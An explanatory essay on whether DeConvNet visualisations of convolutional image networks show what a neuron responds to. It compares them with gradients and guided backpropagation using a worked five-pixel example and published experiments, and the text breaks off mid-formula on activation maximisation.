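# Does a DeConvNet show what a neuron responds to?

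## How a DeConvNet turns an activation back into a picture

A DeConvNet (deconvolutional network) makes a picture from the activity of a single neuron in an image-recognition network. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced it in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* to find out what the inner layers of such networks do. For each image, a neuron outputs one number, its activation. A high activation shows that something in the image set the neuron off, but not what. The DeConvNet starts from this number and runs the network in reverse, layer by layer, to produce an array of values the size of the input image, which a researcher can view as a picture.

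Neurons in the first layer work directly on pixels, so their weights can be displayed as a small image showing edges or patches of colour. Neurons in higher layers take the outputs of other neurons as input, and their weights don't form a recognisable picture, so another method is needed. In 2013 the main alternative to a DeConvNet was activation maximisation, which changes an image step by step to raise a neuron's output. Zeiler and Fergus objected that it needs a careful starting point and doesn't show how far a pattern can vary before the neuron stops firing.

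### The forward network

A convolutional network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes arrays of numbers from the layer below and passes new arrays up. The lowest layer takes the image, which in Zeiler and Fergus's network is 224 by 224 pixels, each with a red, green and blue value. Most layers perform the same few operations in the same order.

The first operation is convolution. A filter is a small grid of weights, 7 by 7 pixels in that network's first layer. Convolution lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the value underneath it and adds up the products, then slides the filter along and repeats the calculation. Each sum measures how well the filter matches that patch (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013, *Stochastic Pooling for Regularization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*). The sums, arranged in a grid by position, form a feature map. Each filter produces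 one feature map, and the first layer has 96 filters. In this network, training on 1.3 million labelled photographs adjusts the weights so that the network gets better at naming what the photographs contain.

Here, a neuron is a single position in a feature map. All neurons in the same feature map share a filter and differ only in which patch of the image they cover.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero, so 3 stays 3 and −2 becomes 0. The feature map still shows where the filter matched and how strongly, but no longer shows how poor the match was where the value was negative.

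Many layers then apply max-pooling, which replaces each small window of a feature map with its largest value. Zeiler and Fergus use 3 by 3 windows that overlap at the edges. Pooling shrinks the map, makes it less sensitive to the exact position of things in the image, and lets neurons in later layers cover more of the image. In *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, Hadji and Wildes (2018) count pooling and shared local filters as the two design ideas behind the success of these networks. However, the pooled map does not record which position in each window held the largest value.

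The top few layers of the stack are fully connected, meaning every unit receives all the outputs of the layer below. These units are also neurons. The last layer has one unit per class and outputs raw scores, called class logits, which a final step converts into probabilities.

### Running the layers in reverse

Deconvolutional networks began as a way to learn features from unlabeled images. In 2010, Zeiler, Krishnan and colleagues trained filters to rebuild each image from feature maps that were mostly zeros (*Deconvolutional Networks*). In 2011, Zeiler, Taylor and Fergus added pooling and a way to undo it (*Adaptive Deconvolutional Networks for Mid and High Level Feature Learning*). In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus dropped the learning and attached the path from feature maps back to the image to already trained classifiers to probe them.

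The procedure starts with an ordinary forward pass. The researcher feeds an image to the network, which computes all its layers up to the neuron of interest. At every pooling window the program also notes the position of the largest value. This note is the switch. The researcher then picks one neuron, leaves its activation as it is and sets every other activation in that layer to zero. From there the signal travels down, and at each layer it goes through three operations:

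1. Unpool: put each value back at the position that its switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
2. Rectify: set negative values to zero.
3. Filter: spread each remaining value over the layer below with the transposed filters.

The cycle repeats until the signal reaches the pixels.

Unpooling only approximately inverts pooling. It restores the position of the largest value in each window, but the smaller values are lost. When two windows overlap, the same position can hold the maximum of both. In that case, the formula in *Salient deconvolutional networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) adds the values coming back from the two windows.

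The second operation, the backward ReLU, was new in the 2013 method. The 2011 networks allowed negative activations (their pooling picked the value with the largest magnitude), and their downward pass was linear once the switches were fixed. Zeiler and Fergus argued that because the forward ReLU ensures feature maps are never negative, a valid reconstruction of a feature map should not be negative either. The backward ReLU depends only on the sign of the signal coming down, not on whether the neuron at that position was active in the forward pass.

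The filtering step is a transposed convolution. *Recent Advances in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) describes this as linking a single activation to many outputs, whereas ordinary convolution combines many inputs into one output. The backward layer multiplies the filter by each activation, places the result over the patch that the filter originally covered, and adds the results where they overlap. If the forward layer multiplies its input by a matrix M, the backward layer multiplies by M with its rows and columns exchanged, and it omits any constant (bias) that the forward layer adds. Much of the literature calls this operation "deconvolution", an unfortunate name because in mathematics the word means undoing a convolution, which transposing a filter does not do.

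Some networks also contain layers that even out contrast between feature maps. The DeConvNet passes the signal through these layers unchanged, and Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this has little effect on the pictures.

The backward pass takes only the switches and the starting value from the image. The filters are the same for every image, and the backward ReLU needs no record of the forward pass. The starting value affects only the contrast, since doubling it doubles every number in the final picture. So for a given neuron, the switches determine everything else about the picture that varies from image to image. Mahendran and Vedaldi call whatever a backward pass takes from the forward pass its bottleneck information, because it holds much less than the image does.

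### A network of five pixels

A network small enough to compute by hand makes the steps concrete. Its images are rows of five grey values, x₁ to x₅. It has one filter, (−1, +1), which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour:

aⱼ = xⱼ₊₁ − xⱼ

The filter therefore gives a positive value wherever brightness rises from left to right. A ReLU follows, then max-pooling over two windows, (a₁, a₂) and (a₃, a₄); if the two values in a window are equal, the first one wins. The pooled values are p₁ and p₂, and a single neuron sits on top:

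z = ReLU(p₁ − p₂)

This neuron fires when the steepest rise in the left part of the image is larger than the steepest rise in the right part.

Image A is (0, 3, 3, 5, 4). Brightness rises by 3, stays level, rises by 2 and falls by 1, so a = (3, 0, 2, −1). The ReLU turns the last value into 0. Pooling keeps 3 from the first window and 2 from the second, which gives p = (3, 2), and the switches record positions 1 and 3. The neuron's activation is z = 3 − 2 = 1.

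z is the only neuron in its layer, so on the way back the DeConvNet has no other activations to set to zero. There is also no pooling directly beneath z, so the DeConvNet first multiplies the signal by z's weights (+1 and −1).

| Step | Signal | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | The activation of z |
| Transposed weights of z | (1, −1) | p₁ receives +1 times the signal, p₂ receives −1 times the signal |
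| Unpool | (1, 0, −1, 0) | The switches send the two values to positions 1 and 3 |
| Rectify | (1, 0, 0, 0) | The backward ReLU deletes the −1 |
| Transposed filter | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | The remaining 1 lays a copy of the filter over pixels 1 and 2 |

With zero shown as mid-grey, the picture is a dark pixel, a light pixel and three grey ones. A viewer would naturally conclude that the neuron fired because of the jump between the first two pixels. This conclusion is sensible because that jump is the largest rise in the image, and it lies on the left.

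The −1 and 1 in the reconstruction come from the filter, and a switch determined where to put them. The image has 0 and 3 at those pixels. Zeiler and Fergus write that such a reconstruction "resembles" a small piece of the original image. In a nearly identical passage in his doctoral thesis, *Hierarchical Convolutional Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, Zeiler (2014) writes that the reconstruction *is* a small piece of the image. At least in this example, "resembles" is the right verb, because the reconstruction's values differ from the image's.

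The other detail is that the picture shows no trace of the rise of 2 between pixels 3 and 4, which lowered z from 3 to 1. The signal from that side arrived as −1, and the backward ReLU removed it. The picture therefore shows what raised the activation and omits what lowered it. Much of the argument over how the picture compares with a gradient is about whether this omission makes it clearer or merely incomplete.

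The same network also shows why transposing a filter does not invert it. Suppose we skip the pooling and both ReLUs and send all four filter outputs, (3, 0, 2, −1), back through the transposed filter. Each inner pixel receives the value on its left minus the value on its right, and the result is (−3, 3, −2, 3, −1), which looks nothing like image A. This subtraction is a convolution with the filter (+1, −1), which is the original filter reversed. This is why Zeiler and Fergus can implement the step by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally.

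### Four meanings of "respond to"

Zeiler and Fergus say the method shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". Others have used or criticised the pictures as if they were meant to show something else. "What does this neuron respond to?" can mean at least four things, and the answers differ even when the input has only five pixels.

**What in this image caused the activation?** This question is about one neuron and one image that has already gone through the network. For z and image A, the most obvious cause is the jump at the left, since raising the first pixel to 3 removes the jump and drops the activation to 0. But z also depended on the right side having no rise as large as 3. Whether that counts as part of the cause depends partly on what one means by "cause."

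**Which small change would alter the activation?** This question is also about one image, A, but answering it means comparing A with images very close to it. If pixel 4 is raised from 5 to 5.1, the rise on the right grows to 2.1 and z falls to 0.9. Raising pixel 5 by the same amount changes nothing. The gradient gives the rate at which the neuron's output changes with each pixel. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) displays the size of a class score's gradient at each pixel as a picture, called a saliency map, to find the pixels that need to change least to affect the score most. Pixel 4 is blank in the DeConvNet picture, even though a small change to it alters the activation.

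**Which of all possible images activate the neuron most strongly?** No single image can answer this. If pixel values run from 0 to 5, the highest activation z can reach is 5, and (0, 5, 5, 5, 5), (0, 0, 5, 5, 5) and (5, 0, 5, 3, 1) all reach it. All three have a full-height rise somewhere on the left and no rise on the right. Image A, with its activation of 1, is a rather poor example of this pattern. Activation maximisation addresses the question directly. Simonyan and colleagues applied it to class logits, starting from a blank image and adding a penalty that keeps pixel values from growing too large. Zeiler and Fergus instead search a large set of photographs for each feature map's nine strongest activations and make a separate DeConvNet picture from each. What the viewer learns about which inputs activate the neuron most strongly then comes from both the backward pass and the choice of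 photographs.

**What information about the image does the layer keep?** This question is about a whole layer. The pooled values (3, 2) alone don't distinguish image A from (10, 13, 13, 15, 14), because the filter ignores overall brightness, or from (0, 3, 3, 5, 0), because the ReLU sets the fall at the end to zero, however large it is. The image (0, 0, 3, 3, 5) also gives (3, 2), with both rises one place further to the right. The switches would distinguish this image from image A, because they record positions 2 and 4 instead of 1 and 3. The usual tool for this question is network inversion, a family of methods that rebuild an image from all the activations of one layer. *How Convolutional Neural Networks See the World* (Qin, Yu and colleagues, 2018), a survey of visualisation methods, separates network inversion from the DeConvNet, which it assigns to finding the pattern in the original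 image that caused a particular neuron's activation. That is the question of cause.

Researchers agree on how the method is computed but disagree about which of these questions, if any, the finished picture answers. Zeiler and Fergus hold that it shows what caused the activation, citing experiments in which the activation dropped when they covered parts of the image. Simonyan and colleagues replied within weeks that, except at the ReLU layers, the backward pass is identical to computing a gradient, which would bring the picture closer to answering the question about small changes. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, pointed out that the switches tie the picture to one particular image, so it does not directly show what the network has learned. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based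 Visualizations*, argued that the method partially recovers the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decision.

These positions can overlap, since a picture could be nearly a gradient and still get its layout from the switches. The most serious objection comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi, who kept the image fixed, chose a different neuron, and found that in deep layers the picture hardly changed. If that holds generally, a researcher can learn little about a neuron from its picture.

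## The case that the picture shows what caused the activation

Zeiler and Fergus claim that a DeConvNet shows "what input pattern originally caused a given activation". They support this with nine pictures for each feature map, a successful repair to a famous network, and an experiment in which they covered parts of the image. In its strongest form, the claim is that the picture shows both where in the image the activation came from and what structure there caused it, with each part "weighted according to" how much it contributed.

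### Nine pictures for each feature map

Zeiler and Fergus chose feature maps at random from layers 2 to 5 of their network. They ran ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which they had not used in training, through the network and found each map's nine strongest activations. They made a separate DeConvNet picture from each activation and printed the nine pictures beside the corresponding patches of the photographs.

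Zeiler and Fergus complained that activation maximisation hides how much a pattern can vary, and showing nine examples addresses this. An earlier method tried to capture the variation by measuring how the activation falls off around the single best image and fitting a quadratic, dome-shaped function to the result. Zeiler and Fergus doubted that such a simple function could describe a neuron in a high layer, which may fire for a dog in many poses. Showing nine real examples doesn't require assuming any such function. If all nine pictures show a dog's face at different angles, the viewer sees the variation directly.

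The other obvious approach was to skip the backward pass and look only at the patches, as Girshick and colleagues did at about the same time. But a patch contains everything in the neuron's window, including whatever made no difference to the activation, and in high layers the window is large. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, give the window's size as 195 by 195 pixels for layer 5 of a similar network, which is most of the image. Zeiler and Fergus expected the backward pass to remove the irrelevant material and leave the structure that stimulates the map. Their figures fit this expectation, since the nine patches for a map differ from one another more than the nine pictures do.

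The pictures also change sensibly with depth. Layer 2 shows corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 shows textures such as mesh, and lettering. Layer 4 is more specific to particular classes, with one map for dogs' faces and another for birds' legs. Layer 5 shows whole keyboards and dogs in widely varying poses. Zeiler and Fergus add that the pictures exaggerate the parts that help tell classes apart, such as the eyes and noses of dogs.

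The best evidence for preferring the pictures to the patches comes from one layer 5 map. Its nine patches seem to have little in common, because the objects in the foreground are all different. In the pictures, the grass in the background stands out, and Zeiler and Fergus conclude that the map responds to grass. If they are right, the backward pass revealed a feature that someone looking only at the patches could easily miss, because the eye goes to the foreground.

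They did not report testing it. They could have settled whether the map depends on the grass or the foreground objects by covering each in turn, or by showing the network a photograph of an empty lawn. Their three published covering experiments involve other maps. The grass example therefore shows only that a DeConvNet picture can suggest a good hypothesis.

### Repairing the 2012 network

Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to find problems in AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition. Its first-layer filters measured 11 by 11 pixels and moved across the image in steps (strides) of 4 pixels. Most of these filters matched either very fine or very coarse patterns. The layer 2 pictures contained artefacts, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to aliasing caused by the large stride.

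Aliasing happens when samples are too far apart to capture a fine pattern, so a false, coarser pattern appears in its place. If an image has stripes that repeat every 5 pixels and a filter samples them every 4 pixels, each sample falls one pixel earlier in the stripes' cycle than the last. The filter's output then rises and falls once every 20 pixels, although nothing in the image has that width.

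They cut the filters to 7 by 7 pixels and the stride to 2. The layer 2 pictures became cleaner, and the error rate fell. In the table, top-1 error is the percentage of validation images for which the network's first guess is wrong, and top-5 error is the percentage for which all of its five best guesses are wrong.

| Network | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky's network, as published | 40.7 | 18.2 |
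| Krizhevsky's network, as rebuilt by Zeiler and Fergus | 40.5 | 18.1 |
| New design | 38.4 | 16.5 |
| New design with more feature maps in layers 3 to 5 | 37.5 | 16.0 |
| Five copies of Krizhevsky's network, combined | 38.1 | 16.4 |
| Five copies of the new design, combined | 36.7 | 15.3 |

The fairest comparison is between the rebuilt network and the new design, where top-5 error fell by 1.6 points. (The paper's text reports a gain of 1.7 points on test images, but the figures in its table that differ by 1.7 are validation errors, 18.2 and 16.5.) Even this comparison mixes several changes. The new design also uses a stride of 2 in its second layer, and it connects all the feature maps in layers 3 to 5, where Krizhevsky's network had left out some connections to fit on two graphics cards. Zeiler and Fergus later removed and resized whole layers, but they reported no network that differed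 from the old one only in the filters and stride of the first layer. It is therefore unknown how much of the gain came from the repair that the pictures suggested.

According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the winning entry in the 2013 competition, from Zeiler's company Clarifai, used the visualisation technique to choose its network designs. It reached a top-5 test error of 11.7% by averaging several networks. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) lists a single Clarifai network at 12.5%, compared with 16.1% for the best single network in the Zeiler and Fergus paper.

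This is good evidence that the pictures were useful to people who design networks, but much weaker evidence that a picture faithfully shows what caused one neuron's activation. The fault in the first-layer filters was visible in the filters themselves, which anyone can display without a DeConvNet. The aliasing did show up in DeConvNet pictures, but it affected a whole layer, so an engineer could spot it even if the pictures didn't distinguish one neuron in that layer from another.

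Some of the artefacts may have come from the transposed convolutions that produce the pictures, rather than from the forward network. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) explains that a transposed convolution makes a checkerboard pattern when the filter width is not a multiple of the stride, because the copies of the filter overlap unevenly. With a width of 11 and a stride of 4, three out of every four pixels in a row can receive contributions from three copies of the filter, and the fourth from only two. With a width of 7 and a stride of 2, the counts alternate between four and three. This imbalance is milder and harder to see, because it repeats every 2 pixels instead of every 4. So the new design should give cleaner pictures even if its forward pass were no better than the old one. The paper doesn't discuss the 2013 pictures, and unpooling leaves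 many positions empty, which would break up a regular checkerboard. Still, cleaner pictures alone don't prove that the diagnosis was right. The lower error rate is better evidence that something in the old network needed fixing.

Accuracy can also improve for reasons unrelated to visualisation. Zeiler and Fergus list an error rate of 13.5% achieved by Andrew Howard, lower than the 14.8% of their own best combination of networks. They credit his result to data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the photographs.

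### Covering the image with a grey square

The most direct evidence for the claim comes from an experiment that changes the image. Zeiler and Fergus found the layer 5 feature map that responded most strongly to a photograph, then slid a grey square across the photograph. At each position, they ran the network again and recorded the feature map's total activity and the probability the network gave to the correct class.

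In the first of three photographs, of a Pomeranian with a ball, the DeConvNet picture shows the dog's face. Covering the face with a square lowers both the activity of the feature map and the probability of "Pomeranian". If the square hides the face but not the ball, the network's top prediction becomes "tennis ball". In the second photograph, whose correct label is "car wheel", the strongest feature map responds to lettering on the car, while the probability of the correct class depends most on the wheel. The third photograph contains several objects, and its correct label is "Afghan hound". The strongest feature map responds to faces, but the probability of the correct class falls when the square covers the dog.

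The car is the most convincing of the three examples. The wheel mattered most for classifying the photograph, but the DeConvNet's picture showed the lettering, which is what activated this feature map. This is evidence that a DeConvNet doesn't simply highlight whatever matters most for classification.

Zeiler and Fergus report that the feature map's activity drops strongly when the square covers the region that appears in the picture. They conclude that the picture "genuinely corresponds to the image structure that stimulates that feature map", and that this validates their other pictures too. This is good evidence because they intervene on the supposed cause and measure the effect. The same square placed elsewhere has much less effect, which serves as a control. But the experiment tests only where in the image the cause lies, so it doesn't directly test their conclusion about which structure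 stimulates the feature map.

The five-pixel network from the previous section shows the gap. Its neuron z compares the steepest rise in brightness on the left with the steepest on the right, and its DeConvNet picture for image A was a dark pixel and a light one at positions 1 and 2. Now cover two neighbouring pixels at a time with a grey of 3:

| Covered pixels | Resulting image | Activation of z |
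|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 3, 3, 5, 4) | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | (3, 3, 3, 5, 4) | 0 |
| 2 and 3 | (0, 3, 3, 5, 4) | 1 |
| 3 and 4 | (0, 3, 3, 3, 4) | 2 |
| 4 and 5 | (0, 3, 3, 3, 3) | 3 |

The activation drops only when the grey covers pixels 1 and 2, exactly where the picture is, so the picture passes the test. But if the DeConvNet had drawn a light pixel followed by a dark one, the table would be the same, and that picture would pass too. It would be wrong, because it shows a fall in brightness, which can't make this neuron fire. Similarly, a grey square over the Pomeranian's face removes the eyes, fur, colour and outline all at once, so the test can't show whether the lines in the DeConvNet picture are the ones that mattered.

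Even the agreement about location is weaker evidence than it seems. A neuron in a convolutional layer has a fixed window on the image. Its DeConvNet picture is blank outside that window, and covering anything outside it cannot change the neuron's activation, so the picture and the sensitive region would overlap somewhat even without training. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the position and extent of the pictures come mostly from this window and the way the signal fades towards its edges, which depend on the network's design and not on its learned weights. A tougher test would be whether the DeConvNet picture predicts the drop in activity better than a plain blurred spot in the middle of the window. Zeiler and Fergus did not make that comparison. They also summed the activity over the whole feature map, although each picture starts from a single neuron, and they tested only layer 5 before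 extending the conclusion to the other layers.

The location of the cause is the part of the claim with the best experimental support, but a simpler method, covering parts of the image, can also find it without a DeConvNet. Zhou and colleagues selected the images that activated each neuron most and made about 5,000 altered copies of each, covering them with small random patches, 11 pixels wide and 3 pixels apart. On average across the images, the region that mattered to a layer 5 neuron in an ImageNet network was about 70 pixels wide, far less than the neuron's 195-pixel window.

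The last two rows of the table show a different gap, which is that the DeConvNet picture leaves out patterns that lower the activation. Covering the right side of image A makes z fire more strongly because it removes the rise that was holding the activation down, and the picture had no trace of that rise. Zeiler and Fergus discuss only the drops in their own experiment. The nine photographs that activate a map most strongly will usually contain no such opposing patterns, so no picture made from those photographs can show them.

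The absence of these patterns affects activation in real networks. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, took the 100 images that most activated each feature map or neuron in a late layer, and pasted a small patch into a corner of each image. In the VGG19 network, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random one. With the patches that activated the neuron least, it fell to 0.94. The suppressing patterns often came from similar classes. For example, a feature map that helped identify Border Collies responded less when parts of a Leonberger, another breed of dog, appeared.

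A defender could fairly reply that the original claim was about what in the image caused the activation, and an absent Leonberger is not in the image. This reply works, but it narrows the claim. The picture then shows what pushed the activation up, given that nothing was pushing it down, rather than weighting everything by its contribution.

### How much the nine images already show

Before the backward pass, researchers search 50,000 photographs for the nine that activate a feature map most. Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that an image chosen this way already represents the neuron. If all nine photographs contain dogs, we should expect the DeConvNet to produce nine pictures of dogs. The progression from edges in layer 2 to whole objects in layer 5 could also come largely from the selection and from the growing size of the windows.

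People can learn a lot about what activates a feature map from photographs alone. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, showed people photographs that activated a feature map very strongly or very weakly, and asked which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. People chose correctly 92% of the time, compared with 82% when they saw images made by activation maximisation and 50% expected from guessing. The new photographs also came from the two extremes, so this was an easy version of the task.

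Accuracy was 73% when people saw only one strongly activating photograph, and it improved when they saw more. This supports the decision to show nine. It also means that much of what a reader learns from a page of DeConvNet pictures may come from the photographs beside them. Zhou and colleagues got a similar result by asking online workers to name the common theme in the 60 images that activated a neuron most strongly, cropped to the region that mattered. For about 60% of the neurons in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme the worker named.

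Neither of these studies measured what the DeConvNet adds, which would require comparing people who see only the photographs with people who also see the DeConvNet pictures. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) provide the closest evidence in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different part of each with a square in the average colour of the pixels it hid, and asked people which copy would activate the feature map more strongly. People were right 60% of the time with no examples and about 67% with ordinary photographs as examples. Blurring everything in those photographs except the most important patch gave no further help. Like DeConvNet pictures, the blurred photographs are meant to direct the viewer to the part that matters, though they are a different kind of image.

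The grass map is the exception, because the photographs alone did not make its theme obvious. Zeiler and Fergus describe only one such map, and it would be useful to know how many there are.

### What Zeiler and Fergus conceded

Zeiler and Fergus acknowledge that the switches are "peculiar to a given input image", so each picture depends on the photograph as well as the neuron. When they visualized each feature map's strongest activation at several stages of training, the picture sometimes changed abruptly because a different photograph now produced the strongest activation.

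"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" states that the pictures are not samples from the model. A sample is a new image that a network generates from what it has learned. The DeConvNet can't generate one because it needs a photograph to set the switches. A picture of a dog's face is therefore a reworking of a photograph of one particular dog, not the network's general idea of a dog.

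In the version published in 2014, Zeiler and Fergus add that the method has a general shortcoming, because it shows one activation at a time and not the joint activity of a layer. This matters for the photograph of the Afghan hound, where the strongest feature map responded to faces but the network still relied on the dog, using other maps. Zeiler and Fergus nevertheless call the pictures "accurate representations" of the pattern that stimulates a feature map, and they cite the grey-square test as evidence.

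In a footnote to the same version, Zeiler and Fergus report that they also tried using the ReLU mask, the record of which neurons were positive in the forward pass, to decide which values to keep on the way back. They rejected this method because the pictures were "significantly less clear", but a clearer picture can be less accurate. Apart from its treatment of the contrast layers, the rejected method computes the gradient.

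## The case that the picture is a gradient with one rule changed

Simonyan and colleagues compared a DeConvNet with backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing gradients, at each type of layer in a convolutional network to show that the two differ only at the ReLU. On this view, a DeConvNet picture shows roughly which small changes to the image would alter the activation, and the error comes only from the DeConvNet's rule for the ReLU.

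### Where the two backward passes agree

Backpropagation sends a signal down from the neuron. Its value at each unit is the rate at which the neuron's output changes with that unit. The signal starts at 1, whereas a DeConvNet's starts at the neuron's activation. This difference affects only the picture's contrast, so both start at 1 in what follows.

A convolutional layer computes each output as a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, yⱼ = Σᵢ Mⱼᵢxᵢ + bⱼ. A small change in xᵢ therefore changes yⱼ by Mⱼᵢ times as much, and the constant bⱼ has no effect. If gⱼ is the gradient of the neuron's activation with respect to yⱼ, then the gradient with respect to xᵢ is Σⱼ Mⱼᵢgⱼ. Computing this for every input multiplies g by the transpose of M, which is the same operation as the DeConvNet's transposed convolution.

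In max-pooling, the output equals the largest value in the window. A small change to that value changes the output by the same amount, and a small change to any other value has no effect. The derivative is therefore 1 at the position of the maximum and 0 elsewhere, so backpropagation, like the DeConvNet, sends the whole signal to the position that the switch recorded.

The DeConvNet and backpropagation differ at the ReLU. The ReLU's derivative is 1 for a positive input and 0 for a negative one, so backpropagation applies the ReLU mask, passing the signal on only at units whose input was positive in the forward pass. The DeConvNet instead applies a ReLU to the backward signal.

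Simonyan and colleagues called this "slightly different" and concluded that the gradient generalises the DeConvNet, since it can also be computed for neurons in fully connected layers, such as the class logits. "Generalises" is too strong, because choosing another layer or neuron doesn't turn the gradient's ReLU rule into the DeConvNet's. Mahendran and Vedaldi treated both methods as members of a larger family of reversed networks and found that they produce clearly different pictures. For the most active neuron in AlexNet's last pooling layer, the gradient was a fuzzy patch, while the DeConvNet picture had recognisable edges.

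### Three rules for the ReLU

Springenberg and colleagues combined the two rules into guided backpropagation, which passes a signal only if the unit was active in the forward pass and the signal is positive. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) notes that Mahendran and Vedaldi used the same rule under the name DeSaliNet.

The five-pixel network shows how the rules differ. Its neuron z computes p₁ − p₂, the steepest rise in brightness on the left minus the steepest rise on the right. For image A, (0, 3, 3, 5, 4), z is 1. In a second case, we replace z with a neuron that computes p₁ + p₂. Its activation for image C, (0, 3, 3, 2, 0), is 3 + 0 = 3, because brightness rises by 3 on the left and only falls on the right.

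In the table, y is a unit's input in the forward pass and g is the signal that reaches it from above.

| Method | The ReLU passes g on if | Picture of p₁ − p₂ on image A | Picture of p₁ + p₂ on image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | y > 0 | (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| DeConvNet | g > 0 | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, −1, 1, 0) |
| Guided backpropagation | y > 0 and g > 0 | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) | (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |

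On image A, the gradient keeps the −1 signal from the right side, but the other two methods delete it. The last filter turns this signal into +1 at pixel 3 and −1 at pixel 4, because raising pixel 3 or lowering pixel 4 would shrink the rise on the right and so increase z.

On image C the DeConvNet makes the opposite error, adding something that isn't in the image. Both units in the right-hand window are zero after the ReLU, but the switch still has to record one of them, and it records the first. A signal of +1 reaches that unit from p₂. The DeConvNet doesn't check whether the unit was active, so it draws a dark pixel followed by a light one at pixels 3 and 4, where the image falls from 3 to 2. Anyone looking at this picture would think the neuron had found a second rise. The gradient and guided backpropagation block the signal, because the unit's input was −1.

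A DeConvNet can differ from the gradient at a ReLU in only two ways. It loses negative signals at active units and lets positive signals through silent ones. According to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2016), backpropagation uses the image to determine which units mattered, whereas the DeConvNet uses the signal from higher layers to determine which units helped.

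*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019) puts both modified rules into one formula, which multiplies a unit's activation by the signal and passes the signal on if the product exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of zero, this is guided backpropagation. Adding any tiny positive number to every activation before applying the formula gives the DeConvNet, which therefore treats inactive units as if they had been slightly active.

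A saliency map can hide some of this because it shows only the gradient's size (in a colour image, the largest of the three colour values at each pixel). For image A it would be (1, 1, 1, 1, 0), an even band over four pixels. Unlike the DeConvNet picture, it would show that the right side matters, but it would not show that the rise there inhibits the neuron.

### Adding up the contributions

Another property of the gradient bears on Zeiler and Fergus's claim that their pictures weight each part of the image by its contribution. Once the masks and switches are fixed, a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max-pooling is a weighted sum of the pixels, and the gradient lists the weights. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) builds on this fact. If the layers add no constants, multiplying each pixel by its gradient and adding up the products gives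 the neuron's output exactly.

For image A, the gradient's sum is 0 + 3 + 3 − 5 + 0 = 1, which is z. The same sum with the DeConvNet picture gives 3, which is p₁, the value z would have had if nothing on the right had reduced it. For image C, the gradient gives the correct 3 and the DeConvNet gives 2. Real networks add constants, so the gradient's sum differs from the activation by whatever those constants contribute. But if "contribution" means a share of the activation, Zeiler and Fergus's claim about the DeConvNet fits the gradient much better.

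### Why the DeConvNet rule is not a derivative

The derivative of a difference is the difference of the derivatives. Backpropagation follows this rule because every layer of the backward pass is linear in the signal from above, as Mahendran and Vedaldi note, even where the forward layer is not linear in its input. Doubling the signal doubles the result, flipping its sign flips the sign of the result, and the result for a sum of two signals is the sum of their results. This holds even with a mask or a switch, because the forward pass has already fixed both.

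The backward ReLU breaks additivity. Signals of 1 and −1 add up to 0, and the ReLU of 0 is 0. But applying the ReLU to each signal separately gives 1 and 0, which add up to 1.

Image A shows the effect on the pictures. The gradient and the DeConvNet both give (−1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for p₁ alone and (0, 0, −1, 1, 0) for p₂ alone. The gradient of p₁ − p₂ is therefore the first picture minus the second, (−1, 1, 1, −1, 0), but the DeConvNet returns the first picture unchanged. If the score is instead p₂ − p₁, with no ReLU on top (class logits have none), every sign in the gradient flips. The DeConvNet picture becomes that of p₂ alone, (0, 0, −1, 1, 0), which covers different pixels.

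Springenberg and colleagues see it as an advantage that guided backpropagation blocks negative signals, because this removes the units that decrease the activation. They acknowledge that neither their method nor the DeConvNet computes a true gradient, and call the result an "imputed version" of one.

The backward ReLU deletes negative signals at every layer, not just at the end. But a negative signal can still turn positive further down, when it is multiplied by a negative weight. This happens when a pixel helps the neuron by weakening something that inhibits it. For example, brightening pixel 3 of image A raises z by weakening the rise on the right, which was holding z down. The backward ReLU deletes this signal before the last filter can turn it positive, so the picture omits some of what supports the neuron as well as what opposes it.

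### Is a DeConvNet one step of activation maximisation?

If the DeConvNet is nearly a gradient, it should have something in common with activation maximisation, which builds an image from scratch by following gradients. In *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) call a DeConvNet "analogous to one step" of such a procedure.

In Simonyan and colleagues' version, the aim is to find the image I that maximises

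S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the neuron's output, ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values and λ sets how heavily large pixel values count against the image. The program starts from some image and repeats the update

I ← I + μ(∇S(I) − 2λI)

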